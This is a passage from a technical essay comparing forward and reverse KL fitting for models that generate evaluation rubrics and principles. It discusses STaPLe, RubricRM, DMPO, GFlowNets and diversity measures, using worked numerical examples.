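Σ p\*(c) · log q(c) = −KL(p\*‖q) − H(p\*)

where H(p\*) is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of its spread that doesn't depend on q. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises the forward KL. Both divergences are zero only when q equals p\*, so a fully flexible generator has the same optimum either way.

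Suppose the generator can write only one criterion. Reverse KL is lowest for B, at −ln 0.68, or 0.39 nats. Forward KL is infinite whichever criterion it writes, because the generator gives zero probability to at least one other criterion that has positive probability under p\*. Language models never assign exactly zero probability, so the table also includes a generator that almost always writes B and one that writes all four criteria equally often.

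| Generator | KL(q‖p\*), reverse | KL(p\*‖q), forward |
|---|---|---|
| always writes B | 0.39 | infinite |
| writes B 97% of the time, the others 1% each | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| writes each criterion 25% of the time | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| matches p\* | 0 | 0 |

If the second and third rows were the only options, reinforcement learning would produce the generator that almost always writes B, and maximum likelihood would produce the even spread, which writes the garbled string a quarter of the time. A crude generator that covers the whole posterior can give too much probability to its worst part.

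In practice, the generator is often limited by its input, because a generator that sees only the question can't match a separate posterior for each preference pair. In the earlier example of two refund pairs, now without A and D, criteria B and C predict the first choice equally well, but C predicts the second better (0.9 against 0.5). At β = 0.1, the first posterior is 75% B and the second is 0.8% B. Maximum likelihood averages them, so the generator writes B 38% of the time. Reverse KL takes their geometric mean and rescales it, which gives B only 14%. Reverse KL gives less weight than maximum likelihood to a criterion that explains some choices well but others poorly.

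Small samples cause different errors in the two methods. Ten draws from p\* miss C 8% of the time, and fine-tuning on those draws then teaches the generator nothing about C. Fifty draws include D at least once 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning starts from the prior, where C has a probability of 0.099, so 43% of groups of eight samples don't contain it.

Stopping training early also affects the result. If each of the four criteria has its own adjustable score, the first forward update raises D, relative to B, about six times as much as the first reverse update does. This is because the reverse update depends on how often the generator already writes D, which is almost never. A short reinforcement-learning run may therefore look cleaner than the posterior it is approaching.

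### STaPLe: maximum likelihood on principles that worked

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) fits the generator by maximum likelihood. Its method, self-taught principle learning (STaPLe), treats a principle such as "Conciseness and Clarity" as the hidden step between a first answer and a better one. The trained model writes the principle and then revises its own answer, so these principles guide writing rather than judging.

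1. The model answers a prompt. If the answer already resembles a reference answer closely enough, the program leaves it alone. For preference data, the reference is the answer that the annotator chose.
2. Otherwise, the program shows the model the reference as a hint and samples 16 principles that might bring the first answer closer to it.
3. For each principle, the model criticises and revises its first answer without seeing the reference.
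4. The program keeps the revision that shares the longest word sequences with the reference, together with its principle, provided that it improves on the first answer.
5. Fine-tuning on the kept examples teaches the model to produce the principle and the revision from the prompt and first answer alone.

The fine-tuned model then starts another round on new prompts. Statisticians call this pattern expectation-maximisation, in which one step estimates the hidden variable and the next fits the model to those estimates. Hiding the reference during revision prevents the model from copying it directly, although a principle could still reveal some of its content.

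In the derivation, the program accepts each revision with a probability proportional to its improvement, which gives approximate draws from the posterior. The actual algorithm keeps only the best of the 16 candidates. In the refund example, with 16 draws from the prior and ties broken at random, this rule would select B about 74% of the time, C 24% and D 1.6%. With a thousand draws, it would select D 63% of the time. Drawing more candidates therefore acts like lowering β, and the selection step doesn't penalise strange candidates. The prior also changes each round, as it does with a refreshed reference, because the newly fine-tuned model writes the next proposals.

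Maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning are closer here than their names suggest. Let w(c) be 1 if a principle improves the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of success is Σ q(c) · w(c), and the gradient of its logarithm is

Σ q(c) · w(c) · ∇log q(c) / Σ q(c) · w(c)

The numerator is the gradient of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes each sampled text more probable in proportion to its reward. The denominator gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare. Ramji and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for their procedure, STaPLe. The two methods are no longer equivalent once training reuses old samples, as STaPLe does by passing over each batch of kept examples three times.

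*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood without the loop. Its model compares two images by writing a rubric and scoring both images with it. A larger model writes the example rubrics given the human verdict, and a filter drops those whose scores contradict that verdict. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples raised benchmark scores by 3.4 to 13.1 points. Reinforcement learning then added 0.2 to 2.2 points, but it held each rubric fixed and trained only the scoring. The rubric writing is therefore a forward fit to the larger model's rubrics, including any criteria that model chose only because it was shown the verdict.

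### Clustering as a constraint on the posterior

STaPLe's discovery step produces thousands of different principles, too many for a person to review. Ramji and colleagues shorten the list by posterior regularisation, which looks for the distribution closest to the posterior among those that satisfy a constraint. Here the constraint gives zero probability to every principle except one representative per cluster. In practice, the program converts the principles to vectors, groups nearby ones into clusters, and replaces each principle in the training data with the most central member of its cluster.

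Replacing the labels has an advantage over the stated constraint, because a requirement keeps its full weight however many ways the model can phrase it. Suppose ten phrasings of one requirement have 6% of the posterior each, and a single phrasing of another requirement has 40%. The constraint would remove nine of the ten phrasings and rescale the remaining 6% and 40% to 13% and 87%. Replacing the labels adds the ten phrasings together and preserves the split of 60% to 40%.

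After clustering, the published lists contain 29 principles for Llama-3.1-8B, 35 for Granite-3.1-8B and 49 for Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often, after four rounds, an automatic judge preferred each model's answers to a fixed comparison model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Revised answers only | With all principles | With clustered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
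| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% |

On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, clustering changed no model's average by more than 0.02. Clustering could therefore reduce thousands of principles to a few dozen with almost no loss, which suggests that they differed mostly in wording or unnecessary detail.

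These counts don't measure how many criteria people have. The researchers set the merging distance by hand and, in the first three rounds, adjusted it to leave at least 30 clusters. Merging also left some principles that are reworded versions of others. Of Qwen's 49 principles, 21 begin with "Clarity" or "Clarify". Some of these differ in substance, such as the ones about medical conditions and historical context, but others hardly differ, such as "Clarity and Structure in Information Presentation" and "Clarity and Structure in Information Provision". Most of Granite's training examples fell under two headings, one about clarity and one about empathy, which the paper links to the summarisation and harmlessness data in the training set.

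### Weighted samples and GFlowNets

Importance weighting is another way to fit p\* by maximum likelihood. The program draws criteria from the frozen prior, weights each by exp(R(c)/β), and fine-tunes the generator on the weighted sample. Every judged criterion contributes to the fit, and the program can reuse the sample any number of times.

The drawback is that a few draws may carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this, where w is the weight of a draw. In the refund example, a thousand draws from the prior are equivalent to about 980 equally weighted ones at β = 1, about 410 at β = 0.1 and only one at β = 0.02, where an occasional draw of D outweighs all the others. Drawing from the partly trained generator instead brings the samples closer to p\*, but each weight then needs an extra factor of p(c)/q(c). For a long rubric, this ratio is a product over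 many tokens and can vary enormously.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* uses such weights to combine hypotheses without training a generator. Liu and Wang's filter is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, because it keeps only rubrics that recover the recorded preference. Ramji and colleagues cite TRICE, a 2023 method for reasoning steps that approaches the posterior through a chain of accepted and rejected proposals instead of one weighted batch.

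Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. For text written from left to right, a common form of the loss is

(log Z + log q(c) − log p(c) − R(c)/β)²

where Z is a number that the program learns for each question. The loss is zero for every criterion only when q equals p\*. On the generator's own samples, the gradient of half this loss averages to the gradient of KL(q‖p\*), so GFlowNet training is then a form of reverse fitting. Its attraction is that the program can also apply the loss to criteria from elsewhere, such as a stored list written by the prior, without correcting for where they came from. But each question needs its own Z, and with stored criteria an error in Z pushes all their probabilities up or down together.

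FlowRL applies the GFlowNet approach to reasoning models, with a learned normalising number of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises the reverse KL, because sampling from the target is impractical.

### Matching a target within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates the forward KL using only the texts in a GRPO group. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each text i a target share of the group proportional to exp(r_i/α), where r_i is the text's reward and a larger α makes the shares more even. DMPO also computes the generator's average log-probability per token for each text and converts these averages into shares in the same way. It then adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to the ordinary GRPO loss.

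The tests of DMPO used models that solve problems, not models that write criteria. On hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, DMPO reached 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Scores rose by 2.0% on mathematics and 2.3% on tasks outside the training topics. These figures measure how good the solutions were, which is only indirect evidence of how many different solutions the model could find.

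The paper attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL, but its derivation suggests another cause. Ordinary reward maximisation corresponds to letting α fall to zero, which leaves only the highest-scoring text in the target. A forward fit to that target would also collapse. DMPO both raises α above zero and changes the fitting method, so the improvement could come from the broader target. A comparison with FlowRL wouldn't identify the cause either, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in how they normalise the target.

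Squared error is a loose substitute for the forward KL. Suppose two texts have equal target shares. When the generator's shares are 60% and 40%, the correction to the less probable text is about half as strong as under forward KL. When they are 99% and 1%, it is about fifty times weaker than under forward KL. The correction therefore weakens as a good text becomes rare, and a text that never appears in the group gets no correction.

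Averaging over tokens also hides large differences in probability. If two 20-token texts differ by 0.5 nats per token, their shares are 62% and 38%, but the first appears in samples about 22,000 times as often as the second.

For criteria, the missing prior is a more serious problem. If all four refund criteria were in one group and α were 0.1, the target would give D 80%, B and C 9.5% each, and A 0.5%. The KL penalty in the GRPO loss would work against this target but not change it. A developer could correct the target by multiplying each weight by the criterion's prior probability. The target shares would then equal the posterior shares when the group contains all four criteria.

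### Useful variety and rewording

The effective number of criteria, exp(H), is one measure of how many criteria a generator recovers, where H is the entropy of the generator's outputs. It equals n when the generator writes n texts equally often and is lower when it writes some of them more often than others. It is 2.4 for the refund posterior and 1.2 for the generator that writes B 97% of the time.

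Counting texts isn't enough, because a generator can express one requirement in many ways. If each text expresses a single requirement, the entropy splits into requirements and wording, as the KL divergence does:

H(text) = H(requirement) + average H(text | requirement)

If a generator produces twenty equally likely wordings of "states the refund deadline", its effective number is 20 when counted by text and 1 when counted by requirement. Only the first term on the right measures useful variety. Estimating it requires deciding which texts state the same requirement. Usually a model groups the texts by meaning and a person checks a sample.

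Word overlap can be higher between two criteria that require different facts than between two that require the same fact. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. By this measure, "states the refund deadline" scores 0.6 against "states the refund amount", which requires a different fact, but only 0.22 against "gives the last date for a refund", which requires the same one.

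### Several samples for one question

The most direct test of collapse is to sample rubrics repeatedly for the same question. Kan and colleagues sampled five rubrics for each comparison in an image benchmark, matched their criteria by meaning and measured how similar the matches were.

| Rubrics compared | Image generation | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different instructions of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
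| Instructions of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

The weights on matched criteria also differed by only about 0.1 between rubrics for the same instruction. The paper interprets the high similarity as stability, which is reasonable for a reward model that should produce the same verdict twice. But a generator that had lost useful alternatives and repeated a narrow set of criteria might produce the same figures, so similarity alone doesn't show that the generator reliably finds the right criteria. The last two rows differ by less than 0.04 for both tasks, which suggests that much of a rubric is common to all instructions.

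A developer can get a better idea of what a generator can still recover by pooling the requirements from several sampled rubrics. Five rubrics for one question might contain eight different requirements between them, more than any single rubric lists. If the fifth rubric adds nothing new, further sampling is unlikely to help much.

### Templates across questions

A generator can also write a varied set of criteria but repeat that set for every question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, checked for such templates in rubrics for medical conversations. Their system, ORBIT, retrieves similar cases and expert-written criteria, then prompts a language model to write the rubrics. It doesn't train the rubric writer, so the test concerns prompting and not a KL penalty.

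The study counted two rubrics from different cases as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.85. Near-duplicates made up 0.08% of pairs with retrieval and 1.29% without it. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.107 with retrieval and 0.070 without it. A medical chatbot trained on the retrieval-based rubrics also scored higher on a hard set of health questions (17.89 versus 10.69).

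A threshold of 0.85 catches copied sentences but misses a template whose wording changes from case to case, so 0.08% is a lower limit on repetition. The ratio of different words to total words falls as a collection grows, so it can only be used to compare collections of similar size. Retrieval also gave the writer expert criteria to imitate, which could have improved the chatbot even if variety had stayed the same. Some repetition is appropriate, because advice on when to seek emergency care belongs in the rubrics for many medical questions.

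### Coverage of what people care about

Variety is useful only if the additional criteria matter. Guan and colleagues accounted for this when they measured EvoRubric's effective diversity. Among the stored criteria, annotators counted the valid, distinct requirements that the fixed basic criteria didn't already cover, then divided by the number of stored criteria. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of the fourth, this ratio fell from 89.19% to 75.16% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 91.62% to 76.26% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

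The number of stored criteria also fell, so the absolute loss was larger. Across the 20 audited questions, the smaller model went from 165 useful requirements among 185 criteria to 118 among 157, which is a drop from about eight useful requirements per question to about six. Invalid criteria account for 4 of the 14 percentage points by which effective diversity fell. The other 10 come from valid criteria that repeated a requirement covered elsewhere, which increased from 18 to 31. The store rejected exact copies but could accept reworded ones.

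EvoRubric trained without a KL penalty, but the missing penalty may not have caused the decline. Its reward favours rubrics whose scores agree with those of other rubrics, which may encourage common requirements. The program also retires a criterion once every answer meets it, so some of the decline may have occurred because the answers improved and there were fewer differences to describe.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, choose a varied set after the criteria exist. A frozen model proposes a rubric for each preference pair and revises it until a judge using it picks the recorded answer. The program converts the rubrics to numerical vectors and selects a subset with a high coding rate:

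½ · log det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n))

Here the columns of E are the vectors of the n selected rubrics, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The rate grows with the volume the vectors span. For vectors of length one, a single rubric has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated rubric raises it to 1.10. Adding a copy of either one then lowers it to 1.07, because the formula divides by n. The program repeatedly adds whichever rubric raises the rate most. The paper uses this method instead of clustering, which makes each group compact but doesn't directly reward spread across the whole set.

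Selection levelled off at about 60 rubrics after 70 preference pairs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the selected set was 3.16 points more accurate than a random selection on RewardBench 2 and 1.31 points more accurate on RM-Bench, another test of evaluators. The advantage over Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses clustering, was less consistent. Averaged over four benchmarks, the full method scored 86.26% against 83.54% with Qwen3-32B, but only 84.60% against 84.45% with Qwen3-8B.

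Xie and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. Part of the levelling off comes from the formula. With ε = 0.5 and vectors of length one, the rate cannot exceed 2, and even a sixty-first rubric unrelated to the first sixty would add only 0.001. But the measured gain turned negative by the sixth batch of ten pairs, which unrelated rubrics wouldn't cause, so the rubrics also overlapped. A different tolerance, set of proposals or source of preferences could give a different number of criteria.

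The coding rate also doesn't measure whether a criterion makes sense. A garbled string could have an unusual vector and so be counted as valuable variety, and D would pass the check against the recorded choice. The risk is small when a frozen model writes the proposals, but a developer who applies this selection to a trained generator should remove unreadable criteria first.

The same paper defines three measures for a single criterion on unseen pairs. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the criterion favours one answer. Precision is the share of those pairs on which it favours the right answer. Contribution is the accuracy that the whole set loses when the criterion is removed. Two paraphrases of the same criterion can each have high coverage and precision but no contribution, because one remains in the set when the other is removed. Removing criteria one at a time and measuring again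 after each removal is therefore safer than deleting every criterion with zero contribution at once.

A set of criteria can predict every choice correctly and still omit a requirement that both answers in every pair met. Only a comparison with criteria that people write themselves, as in RubricBench, reveals such gaps. Experts can also miss requirements, so a generated criterion that matches nothing on their list is worth reading before it is counted as noise.

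### Isolating the direction of the fit

None of the studies cited here tests how the direction of the divergence alone affects the number of criteria a generator recovers. STaPLe and RubricRM use maximum likelihood and EvoLM uses reinforcement learning, but they also differ in almost every other respect. DMPO changes the target as well as the fitting method. ORBIT and the method of Xie and colleagues don't train a rubric generator at all.

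A controlled test could start from a fixed list of a few hundred readable criteria and some garbled ones for each question. The prior's probabilities and the judge's scores would give p\* exactly, as in the refund table. Two copies of one small model could be fitted to p\*, one with each divergence, using the same number of judged samples. Sampling both at several points in training would show which loses requirements sooner and which produces more garbled strings. Repeating the test with a larger model would show how much of the difference was due to limited capacity.
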